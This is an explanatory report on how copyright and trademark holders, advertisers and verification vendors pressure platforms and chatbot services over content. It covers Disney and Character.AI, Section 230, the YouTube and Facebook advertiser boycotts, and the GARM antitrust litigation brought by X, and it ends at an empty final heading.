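# Intellectual property holders and advertisers as unintended enforcers of AI behaviour standards

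## How rights holders and advertisers influence what platforms and AI systems produce

Online platforms and AI developers answer to other companies as well as to governments. Users like to reproduce characters, songs and names owned by film studios, record labels and toy makers, and these rights holders can sue if they have not given permission. Advertisers supply much of social media's income and can take their money elsewhere. Both groups have commercial leverage, meaning they can withhold income, a licence or freedom from lawsuits, and they use it to protect their own names and revenue. The result sometimes resembles safety regulation, as when a platform deletes a chatbot, blocks a kind of image or stops paying the makers of certain videos, although no public authority told it to.

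In September 2025, Disney sent a letter to Character.AI, a service on which users build chatbots with personalities, complaining that bots imitating its characters were in some cases sexually exploitive and dangerous to children. In the letter's closing threat, which Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reprinted, Disney named only copyright and trademark violations, and Character.AI removed the characters. Disney's choice of legal grounds makes sense given what each kind of complaint could win in an American court.

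### Characters, names and faces

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. In the United States, this right can also cover a character in a film or comic. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, a case about a man who sold replica Batmobiles for around $90,000 each, Ikuta (2015) set out the test for the federal appeals court that covers California. A character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, and consistent traits that make it recognisable wherever it appears, though its looks may change. It must also be especially distinctive, which rules out stock figures such as a magician in ordinary magician's clothes. The court found that the Batmobile met all three requirements, even though it is a car and never speaks.

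This test does not depend on whether the copy does any harm. Ikuta recounts that Disney won a case in 1978 over comics that placed its characters in a "promiscuous, drug ingesting counterculture". Disney may have objected to that portrayal, but it won because the comics copied its characters.

It is less clear how far this applies to a chatbot that only talks like a character. Herrera (2026), in *Infringement Through Imitation*, concludes that such bots most likely infringe and that the platform, not the user, should be liable, but finds it unclear whether the law requires platforms to remove them. Studios have got further with claims over images. In May 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the Chinese developer MiniMax, whose Hailuo AI program can produce near-perfect likenesses of their characters (Bloomberg Government, *Disney's Copyright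 Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances*, 2026).

Trademark law protects the names, logos and other signs that customers use to identify who is behind a product. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, an owner usually has to show that customers are likely to be confused about who made or endorsed something. The owner of a famous mark can also object to uses that tarnish it. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) reports that Disney argued confusion, writing that users would "falsely believe that Disney has licensed these characters". Of all these rights, trademark comes closest to covering how a character behaves, because it protects reputation, among other things.

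The right of publicity lets real people control commercial use of their name, face or voice. It comes from state law, so its scope varies by state.

A rights holder, or licensor, can also grant a licence, which is permission to use its property on agreed conditions. When DC's predecessor licensed Batman to the broadcaster ABC in 1965, it let ABC adapt the characters freely for television but kept all rights the contract did not grant, including merchandising. A licensor can instead set conditions on what a character may say or do. Trademark law gives licensors a reason to check on licensees, because an owner who lets others use a mark without controlling quality can lose the mark.

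A rights holder who has not granted a licence usually starts with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Copyright owners can also use notice and takedown, a procedure Congress created in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The owner sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy. If the platform removes the copy promptly and meets some other conditions, it owes no damages for having stored it. The user who posted the copy may object, and the platform can then restore it unless the owner goes to court. Congress wrote the procedure for material that users store on a service, so it fits poorly when a company's own model generates the material. It also does not cover trademarks or the right of publicity.

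### Section 230 and its exception

People harmed by something on a platform have no comparable procedure, and in the United States the law often protects the platform from liability. Section 230, a federal provision of 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that a service loses this protection for content it helped to create, and that many courts ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to what was unlawful. In a case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the court protected an open text box in which users described the flatmate they wanted, but not a search system that the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

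Intellectual property is an exception. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* provides that nothing in it shall "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". Suppose a user uploads a video in which a famous cartoon character teaches a dangerous stunt. Section 230 will probably protect the platform if parents sue over an injury, but it will not if the studio that owns the character sues for infringement.

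Immunity is only part of the difference between copyright claims and claims over other harms. In November 2026 New York's highest court threw out claims that social media companies had helped to radicalise the man who committed the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes two grounds for the decision. Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan were immune under Section 230. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on causation, reasoning that the gunman's extraordinary acts broke the causal chain between the platforms' design and the deaths. The majority limited this reasoning to cases where the allegedly addictive design harmed the attacker rather than the people suing, so a user whom a product injures directly may have a stronger claim. A copyright owner doesn't have to prove such a chain.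 In the Batmobile case, for example, DC had to prove that it owned the Batmobile and that the defendant had copied it.

When Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney, they argued that copyright law entitled them to $150,000 per infringed image, according to *Disney and Universal Sue Midjourney*, which puts the company's 2024 revenue at $300 million. At that rate, damages for 2,000 images would equal the company's revenue for that year.

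This advantage is limited because the exception only removes a defence, and rights holders still have to prove their claims. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that a service is not liable merely because some of its users infringe. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that studios may also have to litigate each alleged infringement separately because outputs differ. Performers are in a weaker position than studios because federal courts disagree about whether the exception covers state law. *When Platforms Infringe* (2024), a law review note, argues that it does not, which would leave Section 230 as an obstacle to many right of publicity claims.

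Section 230's protection has also become harder for platforms to rely on. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it this protection. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that platforms will now have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. That cost gives people with complaints about harm leverage in negotiations with platforms.

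### When the model writes the words

Section 230 covers information provided by "another", and whether an AI model's output ever meets that description is disputed. One side argues that the model composes the text, so its developer is the author. The other replies that a chatbot produces nothing without a user's prompt and draws on other people's writing, much as a search engine does. The Congressional Research Service expected the answer to vary with the product and the legal claim.

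Two rulings that a Californian judge issued on the same day in March 2026 fit that expectation. Both concerned scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook. In one case, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. In the other, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge ruled that Section 230 barred the claim. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the first case anyway in June, because federal securities law barred it.

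In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still treated whether Section 230 applies to generative features as a question of first impression. Some disputes avoid the question. Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 as a defence in a suit over its chatbots, according to a man Fortune (2025) interviewed about the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue Google over false accusations from its chatbot Bard, relying at that early stage on ordinary defamation precedents.

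The exception for intellectual property probably matters more to a site that hosts users' posts than to a developer whose model writes the answer. An injured user who sues the developer may not face an immunity defense at all. The user would still have to prove that the output caused the injury and pay lawyers to do so, both of which are easier for Disney.

### Advertisers and the firms that check for them

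An advertiser that dislikes the content beside its ads can stop buying space without going to court, and without anyone's consent unless it has committed to spend a fixed amount. Brand safety is the industry's term for keeping ads away from content that almost any advertiser would reject, such as terrorist propaganda. Brand suitability is the same practice adjusted to one advertiser. For example, an airline may avoid reports of plane crashes that a bank would accept.

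A platform can address an advertiser's concerns without deleting content. It can move the advertisement, or it can leave the content online and remove or limit the advertising income from it, which is called demonetisation. A rights holder generally wants the copy removed, while an advertiser may be satisfied once its name appears elsewhere.

Large advertisers buy far more placements than their staff could inspect, so they pay verification vendors to classify content and report where their ads appeared. These arrangements developed around websites and video, and they now have to cover chatbots too, since ChatGPT carries advertising.

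Licensors, advertisers and verification vendors are three kinds of private enforcer. A licensor can refuse or withdraw a licence and sue over unlicensed use. An advertiser can withhold spending. A verification vendor can withhold neither licences nor spending, so its influence depends on clients who act on its reports. Because it has a business to protect, it looks for what those clients pay it to find.

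### When an enforcer acts and when a platform yields

Two conditions describe most of what follows from this. They are a simplification, since executives also act out of anger, haste or conviction. An enforcer acts when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the public sees a harm and links it to the enforcer's brand, L is what the enforcer would then lose, and C is the cost of acting. For a licensor C is mostly lawyers' fees. For an advertiser it is the customers it no longer reaches, so C is high on a platform that has no good substitute. The platform yields when

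q × D > K

where q is the chance that the enforcer carries out its threat and succeeds, D is the damage to the platform if that happens, and K is the cost of complying. Section 230 works mainly on q. It lowers the chance that a suit over harm succeeds and leaves the chance for a copyright suit where it was.

Suppose a toy company owns a cartoon fox, and users of a chatbot app have built fox bots that give children dangerous dieting advice. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company estimates a 10% chance that a newspaper story will connect the advice to its fox, which would cost it $20 million in sales. The expected loss is $2 million, while a lawyer's letter and the follow-up cost $100,000, so the company sends the letter. The app's managers see a 30% chance of losing a copyright case that would cost them $50 million, an expected loss of $15 million. Deleting the fox bots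 would cost $1 million in lost subscriptions, so they delete them.

Now keep the toy company and the app as they are and change only the bot:

| Bot (invented example) | Harm to users | Toy company's expected loss | Cost of acting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox that gives dieting advice | Serious | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | $100,000 | App deletes the bot |
| Nameless "diet coach" with the same advice | Equally serious | 0% × $20 million = $0 | $100,000 | Nobody acts |
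| Fox that tells embarrassing jokes about the toy company | None | 10% × $20 million = $2 million | $100,000 | App deletes the bot |

In the last row, p is the chance that the public notices the jokes, because that row involves no harm. Neither condition includes the number of children who follow the dieting advice. If that number rose from fifty to five thousand and no journalist noticed, neither result would change.

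The cost of complying also affects which changes the managers make. If retraining every bot to stop giving the advice would cost $25 million, the managers would refuse a demand from the toy company to do it, because their expected loss is only $15 million. Deleting the foxes is a cheaper way to satisfy a copyright owner, but it leaves the diet coach running.

Harm to users can still matter indirectly. A worse harm is more likely to reach a newspaper, which raises p, and it may drive subscribers away or bring in a regulator, which gives the platform its own reasons to change. How well this works depends on who can see the harm. A private conversation with a nameless chatbot is harder to notice, and harder to blame on someone, than a video with a million viewers and a soft-drink advertisement in front of it. Such conversations are therefore a likely place for a coverage gap, which is a harm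 that no private enforcer has both a reason and the power to stop.

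## Advertisers withdraw from YouTube and Facebook, 2017 to 2020

Advertisers used their leverage against social media platforms years before chatbots carried advertising. In February 2017 The Times, a British newspaper, reported that advertisements from dozens of large companies and several arms of the British government were running next to Islamic State videos and other offensive content (Fortune, 2017). YouTube, which Google owns, automatically chose which videos carried the advertisements and shared the income with the videos' makers, so some of the money could go to extremists.

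A further Times investigation in March prompted advertisers to withdraw. The Guardian stopped advertising, and the BBC and Channel 4 quickly followed. Degun (2017), in *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads*, reports that Transport for London, the Financial Conduct Authority and L'Oréal also withdrew, and puts the lost spending at millions of pounds. By 20 March, when Google apologised, Marks & Spencer and HSBC had left too. Google's revenue from Britain in 2016 was $7.8 billion, nearly 9% of its worldwide total, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017).

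The British government also suspended its advertising and summoned Google to the Cabinet Office. The government was a customer that could also make laws, so Google may have responded quickly partly because it feared regulation.

The next day, in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (2017), Google's chief business officer Philipp Schindler announced changes. Users were uploading more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google would have needed 24,000 people on duty at any moment to watch it all as it arrived, so software had to do most of the checking. MarTech's *Timeline* lists new default settings that kept advertisements off potentially objectionable videos, controls for excluding particular channels, and machine-learning software that found five times as many unsuitable videos as before. In April Google added reports from outside verification vendors.

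AdNews' *How YouTube is strengthening brand safety controls* reports that Schindler put the flagged videos at a thousandth of one percent of advertisers' impressions (single showings of an advertisement). At that rate, a campaign of 100 million impressions would include 1,000 on flagged videos. Those would take up a negligible share of the budget, but a journalist needs a screenshot of only one to write a story.

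Video creators felt the changes most. Some lost up to 80% of their daily income in 2017, according to The Daily Dot's *YouTubers warn* (2017). From 20 February 2018, a channel needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to earn anything from advertising. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023) suggest in *YouTube "Adpocalypse"* that there may have been too many small channels to check. The rule applied regardless of content, so harmless small channels would lose their advertising income along with racist ones. YouTube promised that staff would check every video by hand on the popular channels in Google Preferred, a package it sold to advertisers.

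### Comments on videos of children, 2019

Large advertisers had been returning to YouTube when a video blogger, Matt Watson, posted a 20-minute clip on 17 February 2019. It showed that users were leaving sexual comments under ordinary videos of children, and that some of those videos carried advertisements. Within days, Nestlé, Epic Games and the food company Dr. Oetker confirmed that they had paused or postponed their spending on YouTube. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Disney pulls YouTube ads amid concerns over child video voyeurs* reports that Disney did the same, but relies on unnamed sources because Disney had not announced a decision.

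YouTube disabled comments on tens of millions of videos and deleted offending accounts and channels, according to Dawn's *Nestle, AT&T and others pull YouTube ads over pedophile concerns* (2019). It then promised to disable comments on more videos of young children, and on videos of older minors that seemed likely to attract the same attention. KQED reports that some people welcomed this, while others found it heavy-handed and feared it would hurt innocent video makers.

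By closing comments, YouTube went further than brand safety strictly required. It could have moved the advertisements and left the comments alone, but it is hard to imagine Nestlé coming back on those terms. Closing comments also took little work, because nobody had to judge the videos one by one. The advertisers' interests matched the children's here, but only after Watson had made the comments widely known.

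### The Facebook boycott of July 2020

Civil rights groups organised the next large withdrawal and asked for much more. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, urged companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July 2020 in protest at its handling of hate speech and misinformation. The campaign demanded refunds for advertisements that had appeared beside content Facebook later removed. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 1000 companies pause advertising on Facebook* (2020), it also wanted Facebook to remove groups focused on white supremacy, Holocaust denial or vaccine misinformation, and to stop recommending hateful or false material.

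More than 1,000 of Facebook's more than 9 million advertisers publicly joined the boycott in July 2020. *More than 1000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020) reports that the 100 biggest spenders paid Facebook $221.4 million from 1 to 29 July, 12% less than the top 100 had paid a year earlier. The pandemic was also reducing marketing budgets, so the boycott may explain only part of the drop.

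Three weeks into the boycott, Microsoft had made the largest cut. It had been spending an average of $166,000 a day on American advertisements, according to *These big companies have cut the most daily ad dollars* (Abril, 2020). That was less than a thousandth of Facebook's advertising revenue, which was more than $17 billion in the first quarter of 2020, or about $187 million a day. The top 100 brands together supplied about 6% of Facebook's advertising revenue, according to Search Engine Land's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* If all of them had left for July and returned in August, Facebook would have lost roughly 2% of one quarter's revenue. Its revenue rose 22% from a year earlier to $21.5 billion in July to September, and 33% to $28.1 billion in the last quarter.

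Facebook sells its ad space by auction, which further limited its losses. Suppose, with invented prices, that a coffee chain bids $10 for a thousand views and a local gym bids $9. If the chain withdraws, the gym gets the space and Facebook loses about $1. The gym has little reason to withdraw too. Its customers are unlikely to read about where it advertises, and the news site Verdict argued during the boycott that no other service offered comparable targeting.

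The campaign had also limited D, the damage it threatened, by asking for a boycott of only one month. K, the cost of complying, was high because the demands covered what Facebook recommended to all its users, whereas the advertisers who left YouTube in 2017 had mainly wanted their own advertisements placed elsewhere. Facebook made some concessions, including an outside audit of its brand-safety controls, but it could wait out the remaining demands. Hsu and Lutz thought the boycott might have hurt Facebook's reputation more than its income.

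### Whose videos lost their advertising

YouTube had met its advertisers' demands partly by letting software decide which videos could earn money. Gay, Black and conservative creators sued, each group alleging bias against its videos. To see what the software was doing, Dunna, Keith and colleagues tracked 354,884 videos from 9,695 channels between July and September 2020 for *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (2022). At the time, YouTube showed advertisements only on videos whose makers were earning from them, so the researchers loaded every video's page at least once every two hours and looked for the code that calls up an advertisement.

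About 13% of the videos lacked advertising at some point, but only about 0.5% lost it after publication. More than a quarter of that 0.5% later got it back. Restoring advertising normally takes an appeal and a human reviewer, so Dunna and colleagues treat each restoration as YouTube admitting a mistake.

| Subscribers | Videos that lost advertising after publication | Share of those restored | Median time until restoration |
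|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 hours |
| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 hours |

The software may have been right more often about small channels, or its mistakes there may have been corrected less often. The delays have a known cause, since YouTube told creators that reviewers gave priority to videos with substantial traffic. If a small news channel's video goes nine and a half days without income, it probably never earns much.

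Videos about Islam lost advertising at a rate of 4.2%, more than eight times the average, and regained it in only 1.9% of cases. The researchers looked at examples and could not tell why. Basketball videos had an even higher rate, 6.4%, but many were recordings of professional games, so copyright is the likely reason. Videos whose captions contained words about gay or transgender people lost advertising at about the average rate but regained it less often (21% against 30%).

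None of this settles the lawsuits, which concerned earlier years. The method also misses whatever happened before publication. A creator could upload a video privately, learn within an hour how the software had classified it, and cut the offending scene or give up on the subject. No one could now repeat the audit in the same way, because in November 2020 YouTube began allowing advertisements on videos whose makers earn nothing from them. Creators told Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, that they wanted statistics on demonetisation and its errors, which would make this kind of audit unnecessary.

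*Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) found that makers of problematic videos used other sources of income more often than comparable creators did, and argued that demonetisation was therefore unlikely to deter them.

Andres and colleagues compared more than 11,000 video makers on Patreon, a site where fans pay monthly subscriptions, according to whether they also used YouTube. After YouTube announced stricter enforcement in December 2017, the YouTube users posted more subscriber-only material on Patreon and gained more paying fans. Total toxicity on Patreon rose because there was more material, but the average post did not become more toxic. The toxicity measure is rough because software scored only the titles, and the sample leaves out anyone who had deleted their page by 2022. Still, the study suggests that part of the material advertisers drove off YouTube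 moved to Patreon, which did not depend on advertisers.

### What customers do when they find out

In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024) measured something close to L for ordinary websites, where L is the advertiser's loss once the public links its brand to a harm. They offered 4,039 Americans a $25 gift card from a company of their choice. They then told some participants that their chosen company's advertisements had recently appeared on misinformation websites, and let them switch to another card.

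In the control group, which received no such news, 4% of participants switched cards. The news raised that share by 13 percentage points. The increase was still 10 points when participants also learned that automated platforms place much of the advertising, so advertisers cannot escape the backlash by blaming the platform. Participants who switched did so at a real cost to themselves, which averaged $9.85 by the researchers' estimate.

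This is strong evidence that L can be large, but the experimenters in effect set p, the chance that customers find out, to one. Outside an experiment, most customers never hear where a company advertises, and often the company doesn't know either. Only 20% of the managers Ahmad and colleagues surveyed believed that their company's advertisements had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Among those who asked for a check and whose companies were in the data, the true figure was about 81%.

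Automation explains much of this ignorance. The researchers tracked the 100 most active advertisers each year from 2019 to 2021. In an average week, 80% of those that used automated platforms had ads on a misinformation site, compared with 8% of those that did not. These figures are from after YouTube's 2017 promises, but they cover the wider web rather than YouTube.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (2026), participants rated how likely they were to buy a product after seeing its advertisement with harmful comments either left below it or removed. The average was 53.3 out of 100 with moderation and 49.6 without. When the platform disclosed its moderation, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Advertisers may therefore have a reason to want harmful comments removed even when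 there is no scandal, but a much weaker one than fear of bad publicity.

### Why a platform may moderate too little or too much

A platform might also moderate content without any complaint from advertisers. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model a platform whose advertising income depends only on how many users it has. Some users post more extreme material than others, and everyone dislikes posts more extreme than their own. If the platform bans an abusive user, it loses one viewer but may attract several milder ones.

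In this model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one that charges subscriptions, because it wants the largest possible audience. But when both moderate, the subscription service is stricter, because it can also charge more for a nicer site. The advertising platform may not want better detection software, because it could shrink its audience. These results assume that nobody enjoys content more extreme than their own. If that is true, YouTube would have had reasons to remove some material even if no advertiser had left.

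Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, allow for users who like unsafe content, and add advertisers who fear for their reputation. In the version they solve in full, the platform removes nothing when

λ ≤ r × φ

where λ is the reputation an advertiser loses through unsafe content, r is what it earns per viewer, and φ is the benefit users get from that content. The right-hand side is roughly what the advertiser gains from the extra viewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that unsafe videos cost an advertiser $2,000 in reputation and attract viewers worth $3,000 to it. The advertiser is better off with the videos, so the platform keeps them. If a scandal raises the loss to $5,000, the platform starts removing some. If users dislike the videos, φ is negative and the platform always removes at least a few.

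Madio and Quinn then compare the platform's choice with what would be best for everyone, not counting any enjoyment users get from unsafe content. The platform removes too much when users barely care and advertisers stand to lose a lot. It can remove too little even when users and advertisers both strongly dislike the content, because a cleaner site attracts more advertisements, which annoy users. If moderation is expensive enough, growing fear among advertisers eventually leads the platform to moderate less and charge advertisers less instead.

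The model gives every advertiser the same λ, which fits Facebook in 2020 badly. Hate speech on the platform could damage Starbucks's reputation but posed almost no risk to a local gym's. Facebook had millions of small advertisers like the gym, so it was closer to the case in which advertisers' fears have no effect.

*Clicks, comments, consequences* (2025) notes that by 2025 Meta and X (formerly Twitter) had scaled back measures against hate speech and false news, while YouTube had kept its moderation tools. All three sell advertising, so dependence on advertisers alone cannot explain how strictly a platform moderates.

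## The X advertising dispute and the legal limits on joint withdrawal

When advertisers left YouTube in 2017, they had no common definition of the content they wanted to avoid. Trade associations then wrote one. X, known as Twitter until 2023, later sued the association that promoted it. By 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had restricted how the largest advertising agencies may use such standards.

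### The safety floor and the suitability tiers

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association based in Belgium, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) as a project in June 2019. Rob Rakowitz and a steering group led it. The founding members included the six largest advertising groups (WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic, Dentsu and Havas), whose agencies buy space for advertisers. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against three of them puts the six groups' share of American media buying in 2023 at 52%, or about $81 billion.

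GARM took most of its standard from these agencies. In September 2018 a committee of their trade association published a Brand Safety Floor and a Brand Suitability Framework, and GARM released its version two years later. Both versions sorted content into categories such as online piracy, spam and "debated sensitive social issues". Within each category, the floor described material that was "not appropriate for any advertising support". The framework rated other material as low, medium or high risk and left each advertiser to decide how much risk to accept.

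Gun control was one of the subjects the agencies discussed for the category of debated social issues. There, the floor covered "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful treatment" that demeaned a group or incited greater conflict. The videos in this table are invented:

| Video about gun control | Probable level | Who decides whether to advertise |
|---|---|---|
| A lecture comparing gun laws in ten countries | Low risk | Each advertiser |
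| A television drama about a school shooting | Medium risk | Each advertiser |
| A campaigner's angry speech for one side | High risk | Each advertiser |
| A rant that calls gun owners vermin and tells viewers to attack them | Below the floor | Nobody should advertise |

A toy maker might accept only the lecture, while a news-minded bank might accept the first three.

In June 2022 GARM added misinformation to the floor. The agencies had been arguing over a definition since 2020, because people often disagree along party lines about whether a news story misleads, whereas anyone can check whether a film is pirated. The FTC quotes a November 2021 message in which GARM's leader wanted the definition to include "willfully misleading" content, and gave as an example the way the conservative site Breitbart might select facts.

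### Advertising on X after 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, promising to ease its restrictions on content. X later alleged that some GARM members stopped advertising there within weeks and that others "substantially reduced" their spending (Michigan Public, 2025).

Twitter earned $4.5 billion from advertising in the year before Musk bought it, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy*. Under Musk the company stopped publishing its accounts, so outsiders relied on estimates. Firmer numbers came in 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which by then owned X, filed to sell shares to the public. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 and rose by $116 million in 2025.

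X's total advertising revenue is harder to determine because the filing combines X with Musk's AI business. Together they took in $3.2 billion in 2025, only part of it from advertising. Even the full amount is $1.3 billion less than Twitter earned from advertising before the sale, so X's claim that it lost "billions" over several years is plausible.

It is much less clear that GARM caused the loss. GARM closed in August 2024, yet in 2025 X regained only about a fifth of what it had lost in 2024 alone. This slow recovery fits the advertisers' claim that they had their own reasons to stay away. Musk had given them one when he publicly told advertisers to "go fuck" themselves. But the slow recovery is weak evidence, because some advertisers may have found other places to spend the money.

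### X sues and GARM closes

The US House Judiciary Committee began investigating GARM in 2023. Its interim staff report of 10 July 2024, *GARM's Harm*, drew on internal documents and interviews and concluded that the way GARM coordinated its members was "likely illegal under the antitrust laws". The committee also found evidence that GARM and its members had organised boycotts, according to AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up* (2026).

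On 6 August X sued the WFA and several of its members over what it called a "massive advertiser boycott" (Fortune, 2024, *Elon Musk declares 'war' on advertisers with fresh lawsuit alleging 'massive boycott'*). Two days later GARM announced that it would stop work because it could not afford to fight the suit (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). The suit had raised C, the cost of acting, enough to make GARM give up before any court had considered X's claims.

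GARM's standard remained in use for a while after GARM closed. Four days after the closure, WPP's media-buying agency told business partners that it would continue to follow the standard. Dentsu joined a research project that others publicly described as a continuation of GARM, but withdrew when the House committee took an interest.

X added defendants to its lawsuit, including the streaming site Twitch and, in February 2025, several more large companies. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary very hostile to X, refers to reports that X threatened to sue companies that did not advertise. X also dropped defendants who reached agreements with it. Unilever, the first to be dropped, said that X had "committed to meeting our responsibility standards" (The Star's *Musk's X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025)).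 A company of Unilever's size can evidently extract promises about content by itself, but most advertisers are too small to try.

### Why the court dismissed X's case

X sued under the Sherman Act, the federal law against agreements that restrain trade. A company suing under it has to show antitrust injury, meaning that its loss came from reduced competition rather than from losing customers to a competitor.

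Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026. A central finding was that X had complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented the food company Tyson.

Boyle considered two ways a boycott might have harmed competition. First, a competitor of X could have organised it to win X's business. Pinterest, another social media company, was among the defendants, but X had not alleged that Pinterest or any other competitor was behind the boycott. Second, GARM could have been a middleman that blocked X from reaching advertisers. But GARM did not buy space from X and resell it. The advertisers had organised GARM themselves, so Boyle treated its refusal to deal as equivalent to theirs.

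She dismissed the case "with prejudice", which meant X could not file an improved version but could still appeal, as it did in April. A similar suit by the video site Rumble against the WFA, WPP and others also failed, although JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reports that the court dismissed it without prejudice.

Boyle's reasoning may not survive the appeal. The American Antitrust Institute, a research group, filed a brief that supports neither side but argues that Boyle merged the question of whether X suffered antitrust injury with the question of whether the boycott reduced competition (*AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*). To test for antitrust injury, the institute argues, a court should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from whatever made it illegal. In the institute's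 view, X passes that test because it alleges that powerful buyers jointly shut it out of the market. The institute takes no position on whether the boycott did reduce competition, which a court would still have to decide, so X could win on antitrust injury and still lose the case.

Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, goes further in X's favour. Yun argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, they harm that partner directly, so X does not need to show that a competitor took part.

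The WFA settled with X on 29 July 2026, four months after winning and while the case was still under way. It promised not to restart GARM "or a similar initiative" (WFA (2026)). A spokesperson declined to give the terms. Ten other defendants, including Nestlé, Shell, Lego and Mars, remained in the case. A week later X filed its main argument against them, alleging "an unusually brazen group boycott" (Ars Technica (2026)).

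### Collusion or free choice

Acting together gives advertisers leverage that most of them lack alone. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 million a year on a platform and want a new content rule that would cost it $40 million. The platform can refuse any one of them. If five leave together and nobody else buys their ad space, it loses $50 million and has good reason to adopt the rule. The five could use the same threat to demand a discount, which is why courts and regulators are wary of buyers who act together, even for a good cause.

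X's lawyers argue that each platform should choose its own brand safety standards and use those standards to compete for users and advertisers. If large advertisers agree on one standard, they say, no platform can afford to offer a different one, and users who would have preferred it lose out. X also says that the companies that left acted against their own economic interests. A company would presumably give up profitable advertising only if it knew its competitors would do the same.

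According to The Star's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026), the defendants reply that X failed to show they had acted in unison, and that each had decided for itself where to spend. Their position is more believable because Ahmad and colleagues found that many customers gave up a company's gift card after learning where its advertisements had appeared. A company that fears this reaction has a reason to withdraw, whatever its competitors do.

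Documents support both accounts. The FTC quotes an October 2021 email in which GARM's leader, Rakowitz, told the agencies and others that getting what they wanted needed "more than 'boycotts' or 'pauses'". He then jokingly quoted the *Fight Club* rule against talking about Fight Club. Messages from 2022 concern getting the agencies to "speak as a single entity". But Techdirt points out that X's own exhibits include an email in which Rakowitz told an advertiser that GARM made no recommendations and that members spent their money at their own discretion. In another, he suggested that an advertiser ask Twitter directly about its progress on brand safety and decide for itself.

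These documents don't necessarily conflict, because GARM may have coordinated what counted as unacceptable without coordinating who left Twitter. The suitability tiers are close to a shared vocabulary, which lets an advertiser compare platforms much as shared film ratings help parents. The floor is harder to defend as only a vocabulary, because every advertiser was supposed to avoid the same material under it.

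Critics of GARM also argue on free-speech grounds that a group controlling much of the advertising money can silence lawful opinions without banning them, because publishers need income. GARM's defenders answer that the First Amendment restrains the government, and that a company's decision about what to fund is itself expression. In their view, the suppression came from Congress and X, which forced an organisation to close for discussing where to advertise.

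Under two Supreme Court decisions, legal protection for a boycott depends heavily on its purpose. In 1982 the court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding equal rights. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking cases until the city paid them more, because they stood to gain financially. The civil rights groups behind the 2020 Facebook boycott resemble the Mississippi residents. Companies protecting their own sales look more like the lawyers, although they wanted different content rather than money. A commercial motive helps to show that each company decided alone, but it weakens the claim that leaving together was political speech.

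### What agencies may no longer do

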